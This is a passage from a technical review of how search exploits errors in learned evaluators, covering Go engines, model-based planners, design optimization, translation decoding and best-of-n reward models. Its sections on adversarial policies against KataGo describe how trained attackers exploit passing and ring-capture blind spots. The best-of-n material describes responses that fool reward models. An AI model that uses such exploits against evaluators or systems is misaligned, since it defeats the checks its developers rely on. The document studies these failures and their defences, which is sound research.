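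Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that at γ = 1, a search that explores enough becomes pathological even with a perfect evaluator. Such a search spreads its visits evenly, so its average approaches the share of winning positions in each subtree. According to their formulas, the difference between the shares below a right move and a wrong one shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ(1 − 1/b) per level, where b is the number of moves per position. With γ = 1 and b = 2, the difference halves at each level. Ten moves down it is about 0.1 percentage points, so including those positions in the average hides the obvious difference at the top.

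The theorem requires a very large exploration constant, about 330 for a search of 100 positions. The experiments are more worrying because pathology appeared at much lower settings. But they don't show that chess or Go programs suffer from it, because the evaluator's errors were independent from one position to the next and the search had no policy head to steer it towards sensible moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan found critical rates above 0.9 in about 40 to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, but they leave open whether pathology occurs in real applications.

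### Attacks on KataGo

A superhuman Go program might still make mistakes that ordinary opponents never expose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for such mistakes by training an opponent only to beat KataGo. It practised against frozen copies of KataGo, moving to stronger copies as training went on, and its own tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

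The first attack exploited passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search would pass while its value head gave it a better than 99.5% chance of winning. It was one move from losing by an average of 86 points under the computer scoring rules. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search and took 0.13% as much computation to train as KataGo. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the attack won only 15%. A version that modelled KataGo's search exactly won 88% at 8 visits but 8% at 16. The mistake is so close to the end of the game that even a tiny search can reach the final score.

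Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a hard-coded rule against passing too early and trained a new opponent, the *cyclic adversary*, against this defended network. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. They estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Against the undefended network, the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at 1 million and 72% at 10 million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate at 10 million visits could be about 58% to 84%. Searching 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

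The adversary plays badly by normal standards and loses to amateurs. It places a small group of stones that looks dead, waits for KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicts victory with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The network misjudges the ring in many successive positions, so averaging over them probably does little to remove the error, and the search has to reach the capture to correct it.

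A Go expert on the team picked ten positions from lost games in which KataGo had its last chance to avoid losing. With its original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose the wrong move in all ten. With 50,000 visits it found the right move in five, and with 500,000 in eight. This is better evidence that search corrects errors than the fall in the adversary's win rate, because the adversary predicts KataGo's moves as if it didn't search, and those predictions get worse as KataGo searches more.

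But those ten games were against an early version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final version trained against up to 131,072 visits and learned to set longer traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the fatal mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against the weaker search. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

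In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind found a similar weakness in their own copy of AlphaZero, also by training an opponent against a fixed program. Wang and colleagues report that in Go the opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The opponent won by exploiting the scoring at the end of the game. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the game to AlphaZero, so whether these games count as losses depends partly on the rules.

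In those games, the policy head gave passing such a low probability that the search didn't explore it until the very end, and the value head then scored it as a certain win. In one case the search lowered that estimate from 1.0 to 0.23, close to the true value. But by then passing had so many visits that AlphaZero, which picks the most-visited move, passed anyway.

In chess, the same method beat an early version of Timbers and colleagues' program but not later ones. They think the attacker never won a game to learn from, so its failure isn't good evidence that the later versions had no exploitable errors.

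### Defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to run a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

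Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group will survive, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against each defence.

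| Defended network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% |

All four adversaries in the table used some form of the cyclic attack. Amateur players can defend against these attacks almost every time, so the positions aren't difficult. The transformer result makes it unlikely that architecture alone explains the failures. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program only plays opponents that share its blind spots.

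The defences made attacks require more compute, and more search defeated some of the new attacks. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how quickly extra search improves a program's results against an attacker, relative to how quickly it improves the program's results against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. None of the defended networks did well on this measure against the strongest adversaries.

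*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable in a set of cyclic positions.

### Why search mostly helps in games

A Go program has the exact rules, so when it searches a move and a reply, it reaches the position that would occur in play. A planner with a learned model of the world, by contrast, may be scoring a future that could never happen. The Go program can also score any finished game correctly. This helps during search, as with the passing attack, and during training, because the value head is trained on those results. When an error often loses games in self-play, the training data contains many examples that can correct it. The remaining errors tend to be in positions that self-play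 rarely reaches, such as those with large rings of stones.

Like best-of-n, game-tree search favours moves that the value head overrates. Best-of-n doesn't examine its chosen response any further, but tree search spends more visits on what happens after those moves, including the opponent's best replies. If a reply within the search's reach refutes the move, the move's estimated value falls.

In the KataGo experiments, the opponent found the errors through extensive training. Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train the KataGo network it attacked. The adversary's search during play mattered much less. It did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more visits didn't help.

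KataGo was easier to exploit when it played straight from its policy head, without search. Wang and colleagues tried very crude attacks, including one that plays random legal moves. An older KataGo network playing without search lost every game to the random attack, apparently because the network passed too early. With 4 visits per move, the same network was much harder to beat.

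## Do planners and text decoders exploit the errors of their own models?

Many searches lack the exact rules that let a Go program catch some of its value network's mistakes. A robot may have to predict the results of its actions with a learned model, an engineer may have only a table of past designs and their scores, and a translation program may rank sentences by a probability it computes itself. In all three settings, researchers have found searches that returned poor options because the evaluator overrated them.

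### Planning with a learned model

A *dynamics model* is a network that predicts the next state from a state and an action. A planner can simulate a sequence of actions by feeding each prediction back into the model, and this simulation is called a *rollout*. In *model predictive control*, the planner simulates many sequences, carries out only the first action of the best one, observes the result and plans again.

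*Model exploitation* arises in four steps:

1. The system acts in the real environment and records what happens.
2. It trains the dynamics model on those records. The model becomes accurate for similar states and actions but may be unreliable elsewhere.
3. The planner simulates many action sequences, some of which leave the recorded region. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so an early error affects every later step.
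4. The errors make some sequences look worse than they are and others look better. The planner discards the former and is likely to choose one of the latter.

This is the optimizer's curse applied to plans. Longer plans give errors more chances to build up. If a model had a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, 14% of 15-step rollouts would contain one, compared with 87% of 200-step rollouts.

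One remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) introduced PETS, a planner that uses an ensemble of five. Each network learns from its own random resample of the training data and predicts a probability distribution over next states. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. PETS simulates each action sequence 20 times, using different networks, and averages the rewards. If one network predicts a reward of 100 for a sequence and the other four predict 10, the average is 28, so PETS would instead choose a sequence for which all five predict 30.

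PETS matched the final performance of PPO on a simulated running robot with 125 times less experience. Across four tasks, ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on all but the simplest, and a single deterministic network did worst. This is only indirect evidence that ensembles reduce the exploitation of model errors, because Chua and colleagues compared performance and did not measure how far the chosen plans fell short of their predicted rewards.

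Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, combined an ensemble of dynamics models with short rollouts. Their method, MBPO, uses the models to train an amortized policy, which can also learn to exploit the models' errors. Each rollout starts from a state the system really visited and runs for only k steps.

Their analysis shows what determines the best k. Let ε_π measure how much the policy has changed since it collected the real data, and ε_m the model's error on states that the new policy visits. Let γ be the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy's real return is at least its return in the rollouts minus a penalty, which simplifies to a constant times

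γᵏ · ε_π / (1 − γ) + k · ε_m

The first term shrinks as rollouts get longer, and the second grows. Going from k steps to k + 1 reduces the penalty only if γᵏ · ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 11 steps if ε_m is 90% of ε_π, 69 steps if it is half, and zero if it is larger than ε_π. A more cautious version of the bound assumes that the model's error rises by twice the change in the policy. The best length is then always zero, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues justified using it by measuring how well their models predicted the results of new policies.

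On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Using only one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. With short rollouts, the model's predicted returns tended to be lower than the real ones, whereas exploitation would make them higher.

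The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still covers MBPO, and describes implementations that train on 5 to 20 times as much simulated as real experience. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) argues that no fixed rollout length suits every starting state. Its method ends each rollout when it leaves the region where the model is accurate enough.

### When the planner and its policy differ

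A short plan ignores rewards that come after it ends, so some planners add a learned value function V. The score of an H-step plan is then

r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹·r_(H−1) + γᴴ · V(final state)

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the predicted rewards. TD-MPC2, a leading planner of this kind, also trains a policy network that suggests actions. The value function estimates what this network would achieve acting alone.

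Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared those estimates with the returns that the policy network really achieved:

| Task | Overestimate |
|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, slide task | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 2,159% |

The planner usually does better than the policy network, so the value function may overstate the planner's own results by less than this.

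Lin and colleagues explain the errors with a small example. An agent looks one step ahead, finds a reward of 10 and takes it every time. It never visits the other end state, so it never corrects its overestimate of that state's value. When it later starts from a different position, the overestimate leads it to the wrong end state. An agent that moved to the state with the highest estimate would have gone to the overrated one immediately and corrected the error. In TD-MPC2, the planner collects all the training data, so the data contain few of the actions the policy network would choose, and the value function can keep overrating them.

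Planning at decision time makes the system less sensitive to errors in its value estimates. Under the formulas in Lin and colleagues' appendix, with γ = 0.99 and an accurate dynamics model, a given value error can cause about a third as much loss with a three-step plan as with a one-step plan. But this doesn't help much if the way the system collects data lets the errors grow to many times the true value.

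Their remedy is to train the policy network to stay close to the planner's actions. This more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return on a set of humanoid tasks but helped only slightly on seven tasks from an easier benchmark. A policy network that only imitated the planner and ignored the value function did nearly as well on the two tasks where they tried it. Avoiding unfamiliar actions seems to have mattered more than optimizing the value estimates.

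*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) also attributes inaccurate values in TD-MPC2 to the gap between its planner and its policy network. But *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2 trained without its planner greatly underestimated values and predicted almost the same value for every episode. Training with the planner partly corrected these errors, apparently because the planner's random samples improved exploration. A planner can therefore find good actions that the value function underestimates, while leaving overestimates of untried actions uncorrected.

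### Optimizing a design against fixed data

In *offline model-based optimization*, engineers have a fixed set of past designs with measured scores and can't test new ones along the way. They train a network f to predict a design's score, then improve a design x by *gradient ascent*:

x_new = x + η · ∇f(x)

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest, and η sets the step size. Unlike best-of-n, gradient ascent can produce designs very different from any in the data.

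Suppose a robot design has 60 measurements, but in all the training designs they vary together along a single line. The data then determine the slope of f along that line, while the slopes in the other 59 directions are accidents of training. Even if each accidental slope is only a fifth as steep as the real one, a gradient step moves the design 1.5 times as far away from the line as along it. The next step starts from a design even less like the training data, and repeated steps can end in a design that gets a high score from f but performs poorly.

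*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on seven tasks. Higher scores are better, and the scale differs between tasks.

| Task | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent, one network | Gradient ascent, ensemble average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot body | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 |
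| Hopper controller | 1.0 | 1.035 | 1.586 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.499 |
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| DNA ribosome loading | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.693 |

Ordinary gradient ascent beat the best known design on five tasks, so a search without safeguards often works. On the ant task it did much worse than the best known design, and the ensemble only partly closed the gap. The scoring was also lenient, because each method proposed 128 designs and only the one with the highest true score counted. A method could therefore ruin most of its designs without penalty.

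Trabucco and colleagues' own method changes how the network learns. During training, it runs 50 steps of gradient ascent from designs in the data to find ones that the network may overrate. It then minimizes

prediction error on the data + α · (average predicted score of the designs found − average predicted score of the data)

where α sets the strength of the correction. The second term lowers predictions where gradient ascent tends to go and raises them on known designs. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region that this training has covered. Under assumptions about how smoothly the true score varies and how the network learns, they prove that a large enough α prevents the network from overestimating, on average, the designs that the search finds.

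This method averaged a normalized score of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the ensemble average and 0.750 for a single network. Trabucco and colleagues report that it was the only method to beat the best known design on every task. Its conservative approach slightly lowered its score on the DNA binding task, where it scored 0.945 and ordinary gradient ascent scored 0.977.

### Decoding for maximum probability

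A translation model needs no separate evaluator, because it assigns a probability to every possible translation. The score of a translation y of a sentence x is

log P(y | x) = sum over words j of log P(yⱼ | x and the words before yⱼ)

Choosing the most probable translation is therefore runtime search with the model's own probability as the proxy reward. The gold reward is often BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

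The usual algorithm is *beam search*. It keeps the k most probable partial translations, extends each by every possible next word, and again keeps the best k. A wider beam generally finds more probable translations, but *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) found that translation quality, measured by BLEU, almost always fell beyond a certain width. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Dividing each translation's score by its length raised the best width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but even wider beams still lowered quality. Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the problem its name.

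In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) tried a beam of 1,000 on a Russian–English system. BLEU was more than 20 points lower than with a beam of 10, and 37.3% of the translations were empty. Adding a tuned bonus for each word recovered 22 points.

Even a beam of 1,000 examines only a tiny part of the possible translations. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable translation exactly. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so their algorithm can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far. They tested it on translating 2,169 English sentences into German.

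| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (beam of 1) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

A larger and better model still gave its highest probability to the empty translation for 25.8% of sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation models of this kind need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

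The empty translation scores highest because a translation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, which shrinks as the translation gets longer. If a good 20-word translation has a probability of one half at each word, its total probability is about one in a million. A model that gives a probability of one in 100,000 to stopping before the first word therefore scores the empty translation ten times higher. A 10-word translation with the same probability per word would score about 100 times higher than the empty one. This effect of length fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens (words or parts of words).

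Most of the loss in quality came from the model's preference for short outputs. On about half of the test set, exact search scored 27.2 and ordinary beam search scored 37.0. Dividing the model's scores by length raised exact search's result to 36.4. When exact search had to match the length of beam search's translation, it did exactly as well as beam search.

Search may return a bad output even when the model's probabilities are correct. Yoshida and Goyal (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that a tiny amount of noise in the training text can make the most probable output a bad one. If one translation in 100,000 is blank by mistake, and the good translations of a sentence are spread over many wordings, the blank may be the most common single output. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) gives the simpler example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of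 100 flips is all heads, although it would almost never occur.

Yoshida and Goyal found that bad outputs could still be the most probable ones in LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. According to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), the most probable answer in versions trained to follow instructions was usually good when it wasn't empty, but it was more often empty for open-ended requests.

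Today's systems mostly avoid the problem by searching little or not at all. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes random sampling as more common for open-ended text, and beams of 2 to 5 as usually sufficient for beam search. For translation, *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that a beam of 5 was slower than sampling but gave consistently better results. The problem may also be weaker in newer models. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), wider beams raised a fine-tuned language model's BLEU score and barely changed a measure of meaning.

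How much search is useful depends heavily on the evaluator. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search over reasoning steps with three 7-billion-parameter models. No beam width they tried helped when the score was based on the model's own probability, but when it came from a separate network trained to judge reasoning steps, the useful width was at the top of the range.

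They attribute this to the size of the noise in the scores relative to the advantage of correct paths. Suppose a correct path has an average score two standard deviations above that of the wrong ones, with independent normal errors. It outscores a single wrong path 92% of the time, but it outscores all of 100 wrong paths only about 32% of the time. A wider beam may add mostly wrong paths, whereas each extra draw in best-of-n is as likely to be good as the first.

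### Searching beyond the training data

These searches can all reach far more options than the evaluator saw in training. The ant task's dataset contains 25,009 designs, but allowing only two values for each of a design's 60 measurements would give more than a billion billion combinations. A translation model with a vocabulary of 32,000 can produce more 20-word outputs than there are atoms in the observable universe, but it is trained only to continue human translations. An evaluator can be accurate on everything similar to its training data and still give its highest score to something very different.

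Short rollouts, 50-step ascents and narrow beams all limit how far the search goes. The alternative is to train the evaluator on what the search finds. PETS and MBPO retrain their dynamics models as the robot gains experience, so a plan that fails in reality becomes a training example. Trabucco and colleagues can't test new designs, so they lower the predicted scores of suspicious ones without knowing whether those designs are bad. In translation, more data of the same kind might not help, because a model that had learned the probabilities perfectly could still rank an empty translation first.

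## What happens as best-of-n draws more samples?

Best-of-n sampling chooses only among outputs that the original model would write, but with enough candidates it can still select outputs that the evaluator overrates. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues varied how many solutions their 6-billion-parameter verifier ranked for each problem in GSM8K, their set of grade-school maths problems. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem, or 5.0 nats, and then began to fall. They suggested that the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier eventually outweighs the benefits of search.

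They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They inferred that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

### Declines with newer models

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, write up to 512 answers per question and used a fixed reward model to select among them. MATH-500 consists of harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

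| Test set | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On GSM8K they tried other small reward models too, and accuracy fell at large n with all of them.

One of their examples shows how a reward model can rank a wrong answer highly. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah, so the difference between Raymond and David is 100 pounds. The response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 correctly calculated David's amount as 100 pounds, but then halved that instead of Sarah's amount and got a difference of 50. The response was long and set out in numbered steps, which may explain its score. On another problem, the same reward model ranked a short, correct answer 976th out of 1,000.

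The laundry response also did not follow the required format for the final answer. If the marking depended on the format, some of the decline may come from correct answers that were marked wrong. That might also help explain why accuracy was so low on the two harder sets, even at its peak.

An evaluator can fail much earlier if it learned from another model's outputs. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the whole. They first trained one on PRM800K, a public dataset of GPT-4 solutions whose steps people had labelled. When they used it to judge solutions by Google's PaLM 2, even best-of-n exploited it easily. They suspect the two models' solutions were too different.

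They then made new labels from PaLM 2's solutions. They had the model finish each solution several times from each step and used the results to estimate how likely that step was to lead to a correct answer. They could then train the evaluator on the kind of text it would later score.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) presents theory and experiments in which a process reward model's risk of error grows with the length of the reasoning. But *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with a good match between model, evaluator and search method, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500.

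### Verifiers that accept or reject

A larger n helps only if at least one candidate is correct and the system returns it. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studies these two conditions separately, using samples and scores that other researchers released. *Coverage* is the chance that at least one of n candidates is correct.

On 128 maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the right answer 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The measured figure, called coverage, was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With far more samples, coverage reached 98%, but returning the most common answer still solved only about 43% of the problems.

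Some verifiers only accept or reject, and the system returns one of the accepted candidates. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If candidates are independent, the chance of returning a correct answer is

(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ), with a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts a given candidate, and a / s is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The remaining factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the n candidates. Only this factor depends on n, and it grows toward 1, so accuracy rises toward a ceiling of a / s. With p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, accuracy is 27% for one candidate, 69% for five, 78% for ten and 79% for a hundred.

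Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for programming tasks. They used the standard unit tests from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks as verifiers, and a much more extensive set of tests to determine whether programs were actually correct. Unit tests aren't learned evaluators, but they make similar mistakes. For example, one task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

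Many weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples, because too many of their programs that passed the standard tests were wrong. Drawing more programs doesn't change the proportion of passing programs that are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce more false positives. Iyengar found that the false-positive rate rises with a model's ability and describes this as a replication, but the two measured different things. Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, which ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. For example, if the weaker model is right 10% of the time, the stronger one is right 90% of the time, and every correct program passes, then with Iyengar's two rates about 12% of the weaker model's passing programs are wrong,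 compared with 3% of the stronger model's. The stronger model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each one is more likely to pass.

Accuracy can keep rising with n even when a user would be better off stopping. Stroebl and colleagues scored each correct program as 1, subtracted a penalty for each false positive, and scored a task with no passing program as 0. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though they treated computation as free.

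This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and on those 80% of programs are correct and no wrong programs pass. On the harder half, 1% of programs are correct and 2% are wrong but pass.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved correctly | Average value if a false positive costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 54% | 0.19 |
| 50 | 63% | −0.41 |

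The first few attempts solve most of the easy tasks. After that, nearly all the new passing programs are for hard tasks, and two thirds of them are wrong. In general, at this cost, another attempt at a task is worthwhile only if more than 80% of the programs that pass are correct.

### When the highest score wins

Most learned evaluators give graded scores instead. For these evaluators, Iyengar proves that as n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches the share of correct answers among candidates at the very top of the score range. If that share is lower than the accuracy at some moderate n, accuracy must eventually fall. Otherwise, it may level off.

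Suppose an evaluator gives whole-number scores up to 10. One candidate in five scores 9, and 80% of those are correct. One in a hundred scores 10, and only half of those are correct. Best-of-20 usually returns a 9 and is right about 74% of the time. Best-of-500 almost always returns a 10 and is right about half the time. With a pass mark of 9, the system would return a random candidate among those scoring 9 or 10, and its accuracy would level off at about 79% instead of declining.

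The same scoring method can work much better on some questions than on others. Iyengar examined Weaver, which combines scores from many imperfect evaluators, on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With 4 to 64 candidates, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, but about 43% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA, using a single call to a language-model judge to accept or reject each answer did better, at 46% to 49%.

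Top scores were more reliable in a test on software bugs. An AI agent made up to 16 attempts to fix each bug, and a language model scored each attempt. For every n from 2 upwards, choosing the highest-scoring attempt fixed more bugs than picking at random from the attempts above any fixed threshold.

One might try to predict the shape of the curve from the overall correlation between proxy and gold reward. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) does this for responses tailored to individual users. If the two rewards have a roughly linear relationship, the expected gain is

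ρ · σ · c · √(log n)

where ρ is their correlation, σ the standard deviation of the gold reward, and c a constant. A positive correlation gives a rising curve and a negative one a falling curve. The correlation was negative for a substantial fraction of the queries tested, so a larger n would make those responses worse from the start. However, this formula can't produce a rise followed by a fall, like the one Cobbe and colleagues saw, even when averaged over many users, because every curve in the average has the same shape.

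### How much can the evaluator's training data support?

Cobbe and colleagues found that selection with a verifier didn't help when the set of training problems was small, but helped a great deal when it was large enough. They think a verifier trained on little data learns to recognize the right answers to its training problems before it learns to recognize good reasoning.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the best achievable gold reward depends on the amount of training data. Their answer is that the gain over the original model grows roughly as

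√( min{ log M, K } )

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence, in nats, that optimization may use. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. With little optimization, more data brings little benefit, and with little data, more optimization brings little benefit.

This result follows from a simple model with a large collection of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the responses is suitable. The system receives the results of M comparisons and then has to choose a suitable response. The proof that the gain can't exceed the formula's value has two parts.

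1. **The KL limit.** The original policy knows nothing about quality, so the response it picks has a normally distributed reward. A standard inequality then limits the gain of any policy within K nats of it to K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).
2. **The data limit.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are suitable for a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even a policy that knew the exact quality of every compared response could do no better than pick the best suitable one. The best of m independent normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m), and the same argument here gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

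Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the effective limit. The second limit doesn't depend on how the reward model is trained, so a better training method can't get past it without more data.

To show that a system can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses no more than M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The system then draws about eᴷ of the suitable responses at random and returns the highest-ranked one. When K and p√(2M) are both large, its gain is approximately

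σ√( 2 · min{ K, log(p√(2M)) } )

The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so the guaranteed gain and the upper limit differ by a factor of at most about √2. The same result holds for noisy comparisons if the noise level stays fixed. The system then ranks each response by its share of wins, and the noise averages out with enough comparisons.

### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues then tested the formula on real language models, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. A 4-billion-parameter model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 separate pairs per prompt and 300,000 in total. The gold model chose the better response in each pair, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these choices.

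They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For various n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), they calculated the average gold reward of the proxy's chosen response. They fitted the peaks of these curves with a linear function of √(log M), then did the same with three alternatives. The table gives each fit's R², the share of the variation in peak reward that it accounts for, in three of the best-of-n settings.

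| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With exact labels, R² was between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three proxy sizes. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, it was around 0.95 to 0.96. Replacing best-of-n with a calculation that reweights the same 8,192 responses by the exponential of the proxy reward gave similar results. This calculation approximates the ideal policy of KL-penalized training, but no policy was trained.

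The experiment gives strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises from 2.5 to 3.6, almost linearly in log M, so the square-root and linear fits are hard to tell apart. Statistical tests couldn't distinguish them for the 0.6B proxies, but supported the square root for the two larger sizes with exact labels.

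Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so datasets with more comparisons also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts, and 300,000 comparisons on a few prompts might help much less.

The theory also doesn't fully match the experiment. In the theory, a response that appears in no comparison brings no gain on average, but the proxies in the experiment chose better responses than chance on entirely new prompts, because they had learned something general about quality. To fit this result, the theory's "responses" would have to stand for types of answer that recur across prompts, with p measuring how often they recur. The gold rewards weren't quite normally distributed either. The good fit is therefore mainly an empirical finding, for which the theory offers a plausible explanation.

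### Choosing n

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in proportion to log(pM), because a smaller K would miss possible gains and a larger one would risk overoptimization. Best-of-n uses about log n − 1 nats, so this means increasing n in proportion to the number of comparisons. Their own construction achieves its gain with n growing only in proportion to the square root of that number.

Measuring p for a real dataset is hard, so the formula doesn't give n directly, but it can suggest how far to move from a value that someone has already found. If gold reward peaked at n = 100 with 10,000 comparisons, a developer with 100,000 comparisons might look for the new peak between about 300 and 1,000.

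In the theorem's construction, the proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Like Smith and Winkler's correction, this removes the optimizer's curse, so drawing more samples can't reduce the gold reward. The gain levels off once the information in the comparisons is used up. Real reward models lack this correction, so gold reward can fall after levelling off.

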